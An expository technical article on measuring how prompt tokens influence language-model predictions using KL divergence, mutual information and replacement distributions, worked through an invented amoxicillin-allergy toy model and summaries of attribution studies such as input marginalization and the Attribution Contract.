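# Attributing a language model's predictions to prompt tokens with mutual information and grouped token sets

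## Measuring in bits how a prompt token changes the answer

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Feature attribution assigns each part of the prompt a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. These numbers help users find out why a summary contains a false statement, and help auditors find the words that triggered a harmful reply. Some methods follow gradients through the network, others fit a simpler substitute model, and others delete words and record how the output changes.

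Information theory offers another way to measure how much a piece of the prompt affects the answer. The analyst compares the model's predictions when that piece is known with its predictions when the piece could have been something else, and expresses the difference in bits. This requires only the model's output probabilities, so it works the same way on models of any design. However, the results depend heavily on what the analyst counts as one answer and as one piece of the prompt. "Yes" and "yes" are different outputs for a model, and a drug's name may be split into three tokens. Grouping such items before measuring can change which part of the prompt scores highest.

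### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each token is an entry in a fixed list called the vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands of entries or more. Words can be split in unexpected places. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that several small models each split "Passage", the first word of a prompt, into two tokens, in one case leaving "age" as a token by itself. The vocabulary also has separate entries for "Yes" and "yes".

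Given a prompt, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, where p(y | prompt) is the probability that token y comes next. To produce text, software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the prompt and has the model compute the next distribution. When a question calls for a one-word answer, the distribution at the start of the answer contains most of the information an analyst wants. Longer answers require chaining several distributions together.

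### A toy model

An invented example with round numbers makes the definitions easier to check. A prompt states that a patient is allergic to either penicillin or peanuts and asks whether amoxicillin is safe. Amoxicillin belongs to the penicillin family, so the answer should be no if the allergy is to penicillin, while a peanut allergy is irrelevant. The prompt ends with the cue "Answer:" or "answer:". Each allergen and each form of the cue appears half the time.

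The imaginary model can output only "Yes", "yes", "No" or "no". The combined probability of "No" and "no" is 0.9 when the allergen is penicillin and 0.2 when it is peanuts. The probability that the output is capitalized is 0.95 after "Answer:" and 0.05 after "answer:". The two effects are independent, so each cell is the probability of the answer multiplied by the probability of its capitalization. For example, the probability of "No" after "penicillin" and "Answer:" is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

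| Allergen and cue in the prompt | No | no | Yes | yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| penicillin, "Answer:" | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| peanuts, "Answer:" | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.040 |
| penicillin, "answer:" | 0.045 | 0.855 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| peanuts, "answer:" | 0.010 | 0.190 | 0.040 | 0.760 |

Suppose the actual prompt contained "penicillin" and "Answer:", and the model replied "No". To measure what "penicillin" contributed, the analyst needs the model's prediction with the allergen unknown. A model has no setting for "unknown", so the analyst runs the prompt with each allergen in turn, leaves the rest alone, and averages the two resulting distributions. Here that means averaging the top two rows of the table, which gives 0.5225 for "No", 0.0275 for "no", 0.4275 for "Yes" and 0.0225 for "yes". In general terms, with x′ running over the alternatives for one slot in the prompt:

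p̄(y) = Σ q(x′) · p(y | x′)

The weights q form the replacement distribution, here one half for each allergen. (Choosing the alternatives and their weights is a separate problem.) The expression p(y | x′) is the probability of output y with x′ in the slot and the rest of the prompt unchanged.

### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. The measure goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), and its formula is

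H(p) = − Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

with the sum running over all possible outputs. The logarithm to base 2 makes the unit a bit. A model that is certain of its next token has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two tokens makes 1 bit. Entropy reaches its maximum when all tokens are equally likely, about 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000. Papers that use natural logarithms report nats instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

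For the toy prompt with "penicillin" and "Answer:", the four terms add up to 0.193 + 0.201 + 0.323 + 0.038 = 0.755 bits. With the allergen averaged out, they add up to 0.489 + 0.143 + 0.524 + 0.123 = 1.279 bits. Specifying penicillin as the allergen therefore lowers the model's uncertainty by 0.524 bits. This drop has a serious defect as an attribution score for "penicillin", as comparing the two distributions output by output will show.

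The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short, makes that comparison. For distributions p and r over the same outputs,

KL(p ‖ r) = Σ p(y) · log₂ [ p(y) / r(y) ]

*Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* interprets KL as the average extra surprise of a person who expects r when the outputs come from p. The surprise at an output is minus the logarithm of its probability. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

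The order of the two distributions matters. Attribution puts the distribution for the actual prompt first and the averaged one second, so the outputs the model tends to produce for that prompt get the most weight. This order also keeps the result finite. The actual token is one of the alternatives in the average, so p̄(y) is at least q(x) · p(y | x), and the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 1/q(x). With two equally likely allergens, the ratio is at most 2, which limits the result to 1 bit.

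The entropy drop can be zero or negative even when a token changes the answer. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 and "Yes" 0.1 with a token averaged out, and "No" 0.1 and "Yes" 0.9 with the actual token in place. The token reverses the answer, but the entropy is 0.469 bits in both cases, so the drop is zero, while the KL divergence is 2.54 bits. The drop is negative when a token makes the model less certain.

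Neuroscientists met the same difficulty when they asked how much a nerve cell's firing conveys about one particular stimulus. In *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, Bezzi gives the example of a place cell, a cell in a rat's brain that fires when the animal is at a certain spot. His idealised track has six positions. The cell is silent at five and fires at a noisy rate of around 20 hertz at the sixth. Because the noise makes the response at the sixth position hard to predict, the entropy drop ranks that position as the least informative. The KL measure, which Bezzi credits to Robert Fano, ranks it as the most informative, as one would expect.

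### Three scores from one logarithm

All three scores in common use start from the same log ratio and differ in how much they average over. The pointwise score does no further averaging. It takes one prompt token x and one output y:

pointwise score = log₂ [ p(y | x) / p̄(y) ]

In the toy model, the score of "penicillin" for the output "No" is log₂(0.855 / 0.5225) = log₂ 1.636 = 0.710 bits. The word made the reply "No" about 1.64 times as probable as it is with the allergen unknown. An analyst who wants to know which words made a particular reply more likely needs this score.

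The score can be negative. If the model had replied "Yes", the score of "penicillin" would have been log₂(0.095 / 0.4275) = −2.170 bits, because the word cut the probability of that reply to less than a quarter. Shilpika and colleagues apply a similar score to a model's whole response and found negative values in practice. One of their prompts gave a short text about the Cassini space probe under the label "Passage" and asked when the probe was launched. For the model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the fragment "age" had a negative score, and the model gave more weight to the fragment "entence", as in "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", a muddled reply became coherent. This is a single case, which they chose for its oddity, but it illustrates how a negative score can be a sign that another wording would have suited the model's reply better.

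The KL score keeps the prompt token x and averages over all outputs, each weighted by its probability under the actual prompt:

KL score = Σ p(y | x) · log₂ [ p(y | x) / p̄(y) ]

For "penicillin", the log ratio is 0.710 for "No" and "no" and −2.170 for "Yes" and "yes". The sum is (0.855 × 0.710) + (0.045 × 0.710) + (0.095 × −2.170) + (0.005 × −2.170) = 0.607 + 0.032 − 0.206 − 0.011 = 0.422 bits. For "peanuts", the log ratios are −1.459 for a no and 0.830 for a yes, and the sum is 0.372 bits. This score suits an analyst who wants to know how far a word shifted the model's predictions as a whole, regardless of which output the software picked.

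The cue was the same in both runs, so capitalisation cancels out of every ratio and the sum reduces to two outcomes, no and yes: 0.9 × 0.710 + 0.1 × (−2.170) = 0.422, as before. The paper *Decomposing information into copying versus transformation* (2019) calls this two-outcome case binary KL. It also mentions another name for the general quantity, Bayesian surprise, which fits its use here as a measure of how much somebody learns in moving from an earlier distribution to a later one.

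Mutual information averages once more, over the values the prompt token could have taken:

I(X; Y) = Σ q(x) · KL score of x

In the toy model this is ½ × 0.422 + ½ × 0.372 = 0.397 bits. The result measures how much one learns about the output, on average, from finding out what fills the prompt's allergen slot. It therefore describes the slot rather than the word "penicillin". It is useful to someone who designs a form or a prompt template and wants to know which fields make a difference.

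Mutual information also equals the entropy with the slot averaged out minus the average entropy with the slot known. The entropies for the two allergens are 0.755 and 1.008 bits, with a mean of 0.882, so the mutual information is 1.279 − 0.882 = 0.397 bits. The entropy drop is therefore correct on average, despite its faults with single tokens. It is 0.524 bits for "penicillin" and 0.271 for "peanuts", while the KL scores are 0.422 and 0.372, and both pairs have the same mean.

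Because the KL score and the entropy drop both average to the mutual information, so does any weighted mixture of them, as Bezzi points out. There are therefore infinitely many ways to divide the total among individual tokens, and choosing one requires some other criterion. Only the KL score is never negative, a result that Bezzi and *Novel Brain Complexity Measures Based on Information Theory* both take from work by Michael DeWeese and Markus Meister. The entropy drop, however, is additive, meaning that the drop for two inputs together equals the drop for one plus the further drop for the other once the first is known. KL scores of separate inputs do not combine in that way. For attribution, non-negativity seems more valuable, because a reader can work with scores that don't sum but would be badly misled by a score of zero for a word that reversed the answer.

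### The scores on real models

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, applied the KL score and mutual information to whole sentences placed in front of a question. They call a sentence's KL score its persuasion score. They call the mutual information between the sentence and the answer the question's susceptibility, since it indicates how far added text in general can move the answer. For each of 122 topics, such as capitals or official languages, they took 50 real names and 50 invented ones, wrote questions about them, and put 600 sentences in front. Some sentences asserted an answer ("The capital of Slovenia is Oz"), some asserted it with emphasis, and some denied it. They tested six models from the openly published Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

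Many of the results are what a sound measure should give. Sentences that mentioned the subject of the question had significantly higher KL scores than sentences that did not, for 95 to 100% of the open questions, depending on the model, and 83 to 100% of the yes-or-no questions. Context changed answers about real names less than answers about invented ones, as expected if the real names appeared in the model's training data. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, this difference was significant for 73 of the 122 topics with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. The smallest model showed no such difference.

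In a more demanding check, Du and colleagues tested whether sentences that changed the model's answer to the one they stated had higher KL scores than sentences that left its original answer in place. The scores were higher in 59% of topics for open questions, but in only 34% for yes-or-no questions. The low figure surprised the researchers, who suspect that words such as "not" and "definitely" pull the model towards particular answer words. They computed the scores from the next-token distribution over the entire vocabulary, so shifts that didn't change the substance of the answer also counted. It is unknown whether this explains the weak result. But the study suggests that KL scores for yes-or-no questions need careful interpretation, and the toy model gives one reason why.

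### The capital letter outranks the allergy

The same three formulas apply to the cue. The analyst keeps "penicillin" in place and averages the rows for "Answer:" and "answer:", which gives 0.45 for "No", 0.45 for "no", 0.05 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "yes". Capitalized outputs have a log ratio of log₂(0.855 / 0.45) = log₂ 1.9 = 0.926, and lower-case outputs have log₂(0.045 / 0.45) = log₂ 0.1 = −3.322. The KL score of "Answer:" is 0.95 × 0.926 + 0.05 × (−3.322) = 0.880 − 0.166 = 0.714 bits. The lower-case cue has the same score by symmetry, so the mutual information is also 0.714 bits.

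| Part of the prompt | Pointwise score for "No" (bits) | KL score (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The allergen, "penicillin" | 0.710 | 0.422 | 0.397 |
| The cue, "Answer:" | 0.926 | 0.714 | 0.714 |

The capital letter in "Answer:" at the end of the prompt ranks above the patient's allergy on all three scores, and its mutual information is almost twice as high. But changing "penicillin" to "peanuts" lowers the probability of a no from 0.9 to 0.2, which changes the medical advice, while changing "Answer:" to "answer:" leaves that probability at exactly 0.9, so nobody asking the question would consider the capital letter more important.

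The arithmetic is correct. The cue predicts which of the four tokens comes next better than the allergen does, because it predicts the capitalisation correctly 95 times in 100, while the allergen is a less reliable guide to yes or no. That might matter to an engineer whose software accepts only the exact string "No". But a reader could mistake the cue's 0.714 bits for a measure of how much it tells us about the answer to the question about the patient.

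### What an attribution claim has to specify

Such mismatches are common enough that Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for these models have no fixed meaning by themselves. A classifier takes one input and produces one output, so it is fairly clear what a score explains. A language model produces a chain of tokens, each of which becomes input for the next, so "why did the model write this?" can mean several different questions. Nguyen proposes that anyone who reports an attribution should state five things, together called an Attribution Contract: the output being explained, the features that can receive credit, the process by which the model generates text, what the analyst holds fixed, and the score.

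The output may be the next token, a passage of several tokens, or an intermediate stage of generation. In the toy model it was the exact next token, which had four possibilities, whereas the person asking about amoxicillin has two possible answers in mind.

The choice of eligible features matters most when the model has already written part of its answer. In Nguyen's example, the model is asked to translate "The dog is black" into French and writes "Le chien est noir". If the French words already written are eligible, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict it. If only the prompt is eligible, the credit goes to "black". Each result is correct for a different question. When most of the credit goes to the model's own words, it is a mistake to conclude that the prompt did not matter. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

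Nguyen measured how large this mistake could be on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small public model, using 120 short factual questions. The attribution method was Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients of the model's output along a path from a blank input to the real one. The words the model had generated received 29% of the total attribution, the user's question 25%, the system prompt (the standing instructions before the conversation) 10%, and the formatting tokens of the chat template 36%. When Nguyen kept the generated words in place but made them ineligible for attribution, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the earlier one, where 1 means identical order, and on average just over half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

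The formulas above refer to a next token, so they assume a model that writes from left to right. Diffusion language models start from a masked or noisy sequence and fill it in over many steps in no fixed order, so they have no next token. An analyst has to choose between explaining the final text and explaining one of the intermediate steps.

Whether a token has a measurable effect can depend on what the analyst holds fixed. In the toy model, the allergen carries 0.397 bits whether the cue is fixed or varies, because the two effects are independent. Effects in real prompts are rarely independent. Suppose half the prompts asked about amoxicillin and half about peanut oil, with the probabilities for the two allergens swapped in the peanut-oil prompts. The allergen would carry 0.397 bits with the question fixed to either one, but no bits with the question averaged out, because the probability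 of a "no" would then be 0.55 for both allergens.

Some methods also require fixing parts of the model's internal computation. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Integrated Gradients attributions are guaranteed to sum to the total change in the output if the model behaves smoothly along the integration path. When Nguyen let the routing change at each step along the path, the attributions fell short of that total by a median of 47% even with 200 steps, and the shortfall rose and fell erratically as the number of steps increased. Keeping the routing fixed reduced the median shortfall to 17%. Scores computed only from output probabilities don't use such a path, so they avoid this problem.

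Even scores that look interchangeable can rank prompt tokens differently. Nguyen attributed the same output token using its logit, its probability and its log probability, and the rank correlations between the three orderings of prompt tokens were between 0.47 and 0.62. These figures come from one method on one model with answers of at most 16 tokens, so they are weak evidence of how far scores in bits would diverge. The toy model shows that scores in bits can diverge. After "penicillin" and "Answer:", it occasionally replies "no" in lower case. The pointwise score for that reply is still 0.710 bits for "penicillin" but −3.322 for the cue, so "penicillin" moves to the top. The KL scores don't depend on the reply, so they stay at 0.422 for "penicillin" and 0.714 for the cue.

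The contract does not specify which question an analyst should ask, and Nguyen does not claim that it does. For scores in bits, it also leaves the choice of replacement distribution implicit in the definition of the score. If penicillin allergies made up a tenth of the cases instead of half, the KL score of "penicillin" would rise from 0.422 bits to 1.276 and the mutual information of the slot would fall from 0.397 to 0.145, even though the model stayed the same.

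## Choosing what to put in place of a token

In the toy model, the KL score of "penicillin" tripled after a change in how common penicillin allergies are, although the model stayed the same. The score therefore depends on the replacement distribution as well as the model. The replacement distribution is easy to overlook because methods that delete or blank out a word seem not to use one.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), an analysis of 26 attribution methods that withhold parts of the input, shows that such methods still make assumptions about replacements. A method that always inserts the same default value treats that value as the only one possible. A method that draws values at random with equal chances treats them all as equally common and unrelated to the rest of the input. For any given distribution of inputs, only one way of removing a feature obeys the laws of probability. The analyst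 has to average the model's predictions over the possible values of the missing feature, weighting each value by its probability given the features that remain. For a prompt this means

p(y | rest) = Σ q(x′ | rest) · p(y | x′, rest)

where "rest" is the prompt without the token in question. The weights now depend on the surrounding text. In "hot ___ balloons", for example, nearly all the weight should go to "air".

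### From deletion to the full context

Deleting the token is the simplest choice. It takes one extra run and shows what the model would have replied without that word, which people who write prompts want to know. But deletion is not neutral, since removing "not" from "not allergic to penicillin" reverses the meaning.

Replacing a token with a filler keeps the sentence the same length, but the model may not have been trained on inputs containing that filler. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an example with BERT, a language model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. Suppose somebody trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with BERT's mask token. The mask token never appeared in the sentiment training data,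 so the classifier's output for it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights. Every importance score is calculated using that output.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing tokens from movie reviews and sentence pairs, using ten trained copies of each classifier. They removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and treated the drop in accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered text was to the classifier. Accuracy fell least when they used mask tokens or stopped the model from attending to the removed positions. Deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than the better of these two methods, and replacing them with plausible words often lowered it by over 10 points more. But accuracy may be a poor measure for plausible replacements, because they can change the correct answer. For example, a review with "dull" in place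 of "brilliant" should count as negative. When the researchers also trained classifiers on texts with missing tokens, accuracy on such texts rose by up to 22.9 points and the differences between removal methods nearly disappeared. However, most people who want to explain a large language model cannot retrain it.

Fillers such as "[redacted]" occur in the ordinary text that large language models are trained on, so they have a meaning of their own. Suppose that the toy model gives the safe answer, no, with a probability of 0.95 when the prompt reads "allergic to [redacted]". Compared with this filler, "penicillin" has a pointwise score of log₂(0.9 / 0.95) = −0.078 bits for a no, as if a penicillin allergy were a slight reason to give amoxicillin. "Peanuts" has a KL score of 2.750 bits, far above the limit of 1 bit that applies when averaging over two equally likely allergens. No such limit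 applies here, because a filler or a deletion gives the actual token no weight.

The link to mutual information breaks as well. If r is the output distribution for a fixed filler, the average KL score over the possible tokens is

Σ q(x) · KL( p(· | x) ‖ r ) = I(X; Y) + KL( p̄ ‖ r )

With the filler "[redacted]", the average is 1.390 bits. Only 0.397 bits of that is mutual information, and the other 0.993 bits come from the difference between the filler and a typical allergen.

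Uniform draws from the vocabulary include the actual token, but they give it a tiny weight and fill the prompt mostly with nonsense, such as "allergic to ;" or "allergic to although". The model's own left-to-right predictions give more sensible replacements, and a single run over the text before the slot yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. However, these probabilities don't account for the text after the slot. After "The", the model might give a high probability to "man", which doesn't make sense if the next word is "officer".

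Using the text on both sides solves this, and it can change the scores a lot. People ask about amoxicillin more often when the allergy is to penicillin, so the question at the end of the toy prompt is evidence about the allergen. Suppose it raises the probability of "penicillin" from 0.5 to 0.9. The averaged probability of a no becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, and the pointwise score of "penicillin" falls to log₂(0.9 / 0.83) = 0.117 bits. The table compares this score with those from the other choices. Its figures for deletion and uniform draws are also invented.

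| What replaces "penicillin" | Probability of a no with the replacement | Pointwise score for a no (bits) | KL score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.70 | 0.363 | 0.168 |
| The filler "[redacted]" | 0.95 | −0.078 | 0.030 |
| Uniform draws from the vocabulary | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.326 |
| Left-to-right prediction, even between the allergens | 0.55 | 0.710 | 0.422 |
| Prediction from the text on both sides | 0.83 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

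The probability of a "no" for the actual prompt is 0.9 in every row. The rows differ because each one compares the actual prompt with a different alternative.

### Input marginalization

Researchers applied the two-sided approach to text classifiers before applying it to models that generate text. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) masked one token at a time and used BERT to obtain a probability for every word that could fill the gap. They ran the classifier with each plausible candidate, averaged the results weighted by BERT's probabilities, and compared the average with the prediction for the original text.

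One of their examples is the positive review "It's also, clearly, great fun." The classifier gave it a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, the usual method at the time, lowered the probability to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gave 0.457, but BERT assigned "not" a weight of only 0.002, so it hardly affected the weighted average. Across 500 explanations, words that human annotators had marked as neutral received an average score of 0.053 with this averaging method and 0.175 with the padding token.

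Kim and colleagues also tried other weights. In their examples, uniform weights failed to pick out the important words, and weights based on word frequency did only slightly better. BERT's weights picked out the important words but also gave high scores to "film" and "movie", which have little to do with whether a review is favourable. After they trained BERT further on movie reviews, the score for "film" dropped from 0.256 to 0.007 and for "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. These examples are single sentences, but they illustrate that the replacement model needs training on the kind of text it fills in.

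Their score is a difference in log odds, where the odds are the probability of a class divided by the probability of all other classes, so it combines two pointwise scores. In the original toy model with even weights, "penicillin" has pointwise scores of 0.710 for a no and −2.170 for a yes, and its log-odds score is the difference, 2.880 bits. Input marginalization is a precedent for the choice of weights, but its scores are not comparable with those used here.

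*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) cast doubt on the practical advantage of input marginalization. Pham and colleagues noticed that Kim and colleagues had tested the method by replacing high-scoring words with BERT's suggestions, which favours a method that also relies on BERT. Input marginalization again came first in that test, but it did worse than the simple deletion method when Pham and colleagues deleted the high-scoring words instead. They found no evidence that it was better than deletion in four further evaluations, including agreement with human annotators.

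One explanation is that deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points, so there was little unnaturalness to correct. The classifiers were all versions of BERT, so the result may not hold for models that generate text. Even so, the case for two-sided weights rests more on what the resulting numbers mean than on a proven gain in accuracy.

### Weights from the model itself

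BERT may assign different probabilities to replacement words than the model under study does. Shilpika and colleagues avoid this mismatch by calculating the weights from the language model's own probabilities. However, a left-to-right model predicts a token only from the tokens before it. Bayes' rule gets around this limitation by reversing the direction of a conditional probability.

Let a be the text before the slot, b the rest of the prompt after it, x the actual token and r the model's response. To obtain the probability of the response with the token unknown, the analyst sums over every token x′ in the vocabulary:

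p(r | a, b) = Σ B(x′) · p(r | a, x′, b)

Here B(x′) is the probability that x′ fills the slot given the text on both sides. By Bayes' rule,

B(x′) = p(x′ | a) · p(b | a, x′) / Σ p(x″ | a) · p(b | a, x″)

with the sum in the denominator again running over the vocabulary. The model supplies every term on the right. The probability p(x′ | a) is its ordinary next-token prediction. To find p(b | a, x′), the analyst puts x′ in the slot, feeds the model the rest of the prompt, and multiplies the probabilities that it gave to each successive token. The same run can continue through the response to yield p(r | a, x′, b). The analyst fixes the response in advance and only reads off its probability, so the model does not generate anything new.

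In the toy prompt, p(x′ | a) is 0.5 for both allergens. If the model gives the remaining text a probability of 0.0009 after "penicillin" and 0.0001 after "peanuts", then B("penicillin") = (0.5 × 0.0009) / (0.5 × 0.0009 + 0.5 × 0.0001) = 0.9, the weight used above. An alternative that fits the earlier text but makes the later text unlikely gets a low weight.

The attribution score is the log ratio

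A(x) = log₂ [ p(r | a, x, b) / p(r | a, b) ]

This is the pointwise score, with B as the replacement distribution and the whole response as the output. Its average over tokens and responses is the mutual information between the slot and the response, given the rest of the prompt.

Applying Bayes' rule once more gives the same score in another form:

A(x) = log₂ [ p(x | a, b, r) / B(x) ]

The numerator is the probability that x fills the slot once the response is also known. The score is positive if reading the response would make someone more confident that the slot contained x, and negative if it would make them less confident. In the toy model, the reply "no" raises the probability of "penicillin" from 0.9 to 0.976, so the score, log₂(0.976 / 0.9), is again 0.117 bits.

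Shilpika and colleagues describe the method as parameter-free, because the user does not choose a filler or a number of samples. But it assumes that the model's own distribution over texts is the right one to use. That assumption is less obviously right for instruction-tuned models, because instruction tuning typically teaches a model to produce good replies rather than to predict what users write. A hospital that knows how common each allergy is among its patients may prefer to use those figures instead.

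### How predictable each token is

Shilpika and colleagues tested the method with seven short prompts, adapted from standard benchmarks, on eight models ranging from GPT-2 (137 million parameters) to Qwen3 (1.7 billion). Some prompts were stories to continue and others were questions, including a deceptive one asking what year Albert Einstein visited Mars. For each model and prompt, they explained one response from greedy decoding and one from top-p sampling. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it gives only one response. Top-p sampling draws from the most probable tokens, so they ran each prompt 500 times and explained the most frequent response.

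For each position they also computed two entropies. The first is the entropy of B, which measures how uncertain the token is given the rest of the prompt. The second is its entropy once the response is also known. Entropy was mostly low for tokens with scores near zero and higher for tokens with clearly positive or negative scores. Knowing the response nearly always reduced the entropy, and the reduction was larger for tokens with high scores.

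In another experiment, the researchers replaced each token with its most probable alternatives, enough to cover 90% of the probability, and had the model write a new response each time. Tokens with large positive or negative scores produced more varied responses, sometimes even with fewer alternatives. This supports the score as a measure of sensitivity, although the researchers treated responses as different unless every token matched, so even trivial changes in wording counted.

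### Why predictable tokens score low

The link between low entropy and low scores is partly a mathematical necessity. As before, the ratio inside the logarithm is at most one divided by the weight of the actual token, which is now B(x), so

A(x) ≤ log₂ [ 1 / B(x) ]

The KL score of x is an average of pointwise scores, so the same ceiling applies to it. Averaging both sides over the tokens that could fill the slot turns the right-hand side into the formula for entropy:

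I(X; R | rest) ≤ H(X | rest)

A token's mutual information with the response cannot exceed its entropy given the rest of the prompt. Here, the slot's mutual information is 0.163 bits and its entropy is 0.469 bits. Pointwise scores also have a ceiling, which depends on the token's weight. With a weight of 0.9, "penicillin" cannot score above log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits, however strongly the model depends on it. The ceiling for "peanuts" is 3.322 bits. Pointwise scores have no corresponding floor, so a predictable token can have a very negative score if some unlikely alternative would have made the response far more probable.

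Pham and colleagues found that this ceiling affects input marginalization in practice. In one example, a classifier was used to judge whether "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" contradicts a second sentence in which people prepare cars for racing. Human annotators marked "hot" and "air" as important. But with "air balloons" visible, BERT predicted "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, which would limit a score in bits to 0.0004. Input marginalization gave "hot" almost no importance, and it did the same each of the three times the researchers replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights.

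Such cases are common. On three datasets, BERT's first guess for a missing word was the original word 49, 59 and 65% of the time, and these correct guesses had an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. A word with a probability in that range has a ceiling of 0.2 to 0.3 bits.

Pham and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw, and it is one if the aim is to find the words that a model uses. The score measures only what a word adds for somebody who has already read the rest of the prompt, and "hot" adds almost nothing to "air balloons". A reader may wrongly take a low score as proof that the model ignored the word. If a prompt mentions the penicillin allergy twice, each mention makes the other predictable and both can score close to zero, even though removing both would change the advice. Replacing related tokens together reduces this problem.

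### When the score and the entropy disagree

Three tokens stood out in the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The first was the question mark in "When was the Cassini launched?" Its score was near zero, yet the response drastically changed the probabilities at that position. The model had begun its response with "1997?", so after "launched" the word "in" now fitted better than a question mark, as in "launched in 1997?" A pointwise score measures only the change in the actual token's probability, so it stays near zero if that probability barely changes, even when the probabilities of the alternatives shift.

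Shilpika and colleagues detected this shift with a KL divergence of 12.15 between the distributions with and without the response. They put the distribution without the response first. The amount of information that the response carries about the slot requires the opposite order:

KL( p(x | a, b, r) ‖ B(x) )

The order matters a great deal when a response almost rules out a token that had seemed likely. Suppose two tokens start out equally probable and the response changes their probabilities to 0.999 and 0.001. The response then carries 0.99 bits about the slot, just under the 1-bit maximum for two equally likely options. The divergence in the reverse order is 3.98 bits, and it would keep rising as the smaller probability approached zero. The figure of 12.15 is therefore a good indicator that the distribution changed, but it does not mean that the response carried that much information about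 a punctuation mark.

The second case was "police" in a story that began "The police officer walked into the room". The response, in which the officer examines a doorknob, made the model less certain about the word, raising the entropy. "Customs" and "security" were considerably more probable than "police". Shilpika and colleagues suggest that this reflects American usage in the training data. That seems doubtful, since "police officer" is standard American English and customs officers do a different job.

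Mutual information rules out a rise in entropy only on average over all possible responses. In the toy model with a weight of 0.9 for "penicillin", the entropy of the allergen is 0.469 bits before the reply. A "no" has a probability of 0.83 and lowers the entropy to 0.164 bits. A "yes" has a probability of 0.17 and raises it to 0.998 bits, because it leaves the two allergens almost equally likely. The average reduction is 0.83 × 0.305 − 0.17 × 0.529 = 0.163 bits, which is the mutual information. A single response that increases the uncertainty, as in the "police" story, is therefore not a sign of an error.

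The third case was the fragment "age" in "Passage", whose negative score had led the researchers to try the label "Sentence" instead. When they replaced only the fragment, producing the non-word "Passentence", the model gave the same coherent reply as with "Sentence". They infer that texts with the labels "Passage" and "Question" were rare in the model's training data, but one prompt cannot establish that. The case does show that replacing one token at a time can mean testing the model on strings no person would write, because the rest of the word stays in place.

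### Entropy as a sign of poor training

Shilpika and colleagues call a token with high entropy and a score near zero a noise token, because the rest of the prompt does not determine it and it does not affect the response. They think a well-trained model should have few noise tokens for reasonable prompts, and that a large number indicates that training did not converge, meaning that the model did not fully learn the distribution of its training texts. The two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, had higher entropies at near-zero scores than the others.

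However, a perfect model would also produce such tokens. Suppose the toy prompt began "Dr. Chang asks" and never mentioned the doctor again. If a thousand surnames were equally likely, the entropy would be about 10 bits. The name has no bearing on whether amoxicillin is safe, so its score should be zero. A model that was more certain of the name, or that let it influence the medical advice, would be worse. The prompts in the study contain few free choices of this kind. Both stories with a named character mention the name twice, so each mention largely determines the other.

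The older models' results could also have explanations other than poor convergence. GPT-2 is much smaller than the rest, and both models learned from different texts. A fairer test would apply the same prompts to one model at successive stages of its training and check whether noise tokens become rarer. Shilpika and colleagues plan to study such intermediate versions.

### The cost of summing over the vocabulary

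The method runs the model once for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. A prompt of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 therefore require 1.5 million runs, each covering the altered prompt and the response. Shilpika and colleagues used an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, on a supercomputer, and the computing time rose with vocabulary size. They also had to slow the calculations down to make them repeatable, because graphics processors add numbers in varying order, and the resulting rounding differences can slightly change the probabilities for the same prompt from one run to the next.

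They propose to sum only over the most probable alternatives but have not yet tested this. Results for input marginalization are encouraging. When Kim and colleagues ignored all candidates with a probability below 0.00001, an average of 791 out of 30,522 remained, and the scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full sum. With 33 candidates on average, the correlation was still 0.993. Pham and colleagues used only the ten most probable candidates, which covered 81 to 92% of the probability, depending on the dataset. This did not change their conclusions about the method as a whole, but the scores correlated at only 0.72 with those from the longer list, so ten candidates seem too few for judging individual words.

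The saving is less certain for a model that generates text from left to right. BERT ranks all candidates in a single run using the text on both sides of the slot, but a single run of a left-to-right model ranks them using only the text before it. A shortlist from that ranking may miss a word that becomes likely only because of what follows, such as "police" before "officer". The analyst could take the shortlist from a model like BERT and then calculate the weights with the model under study.

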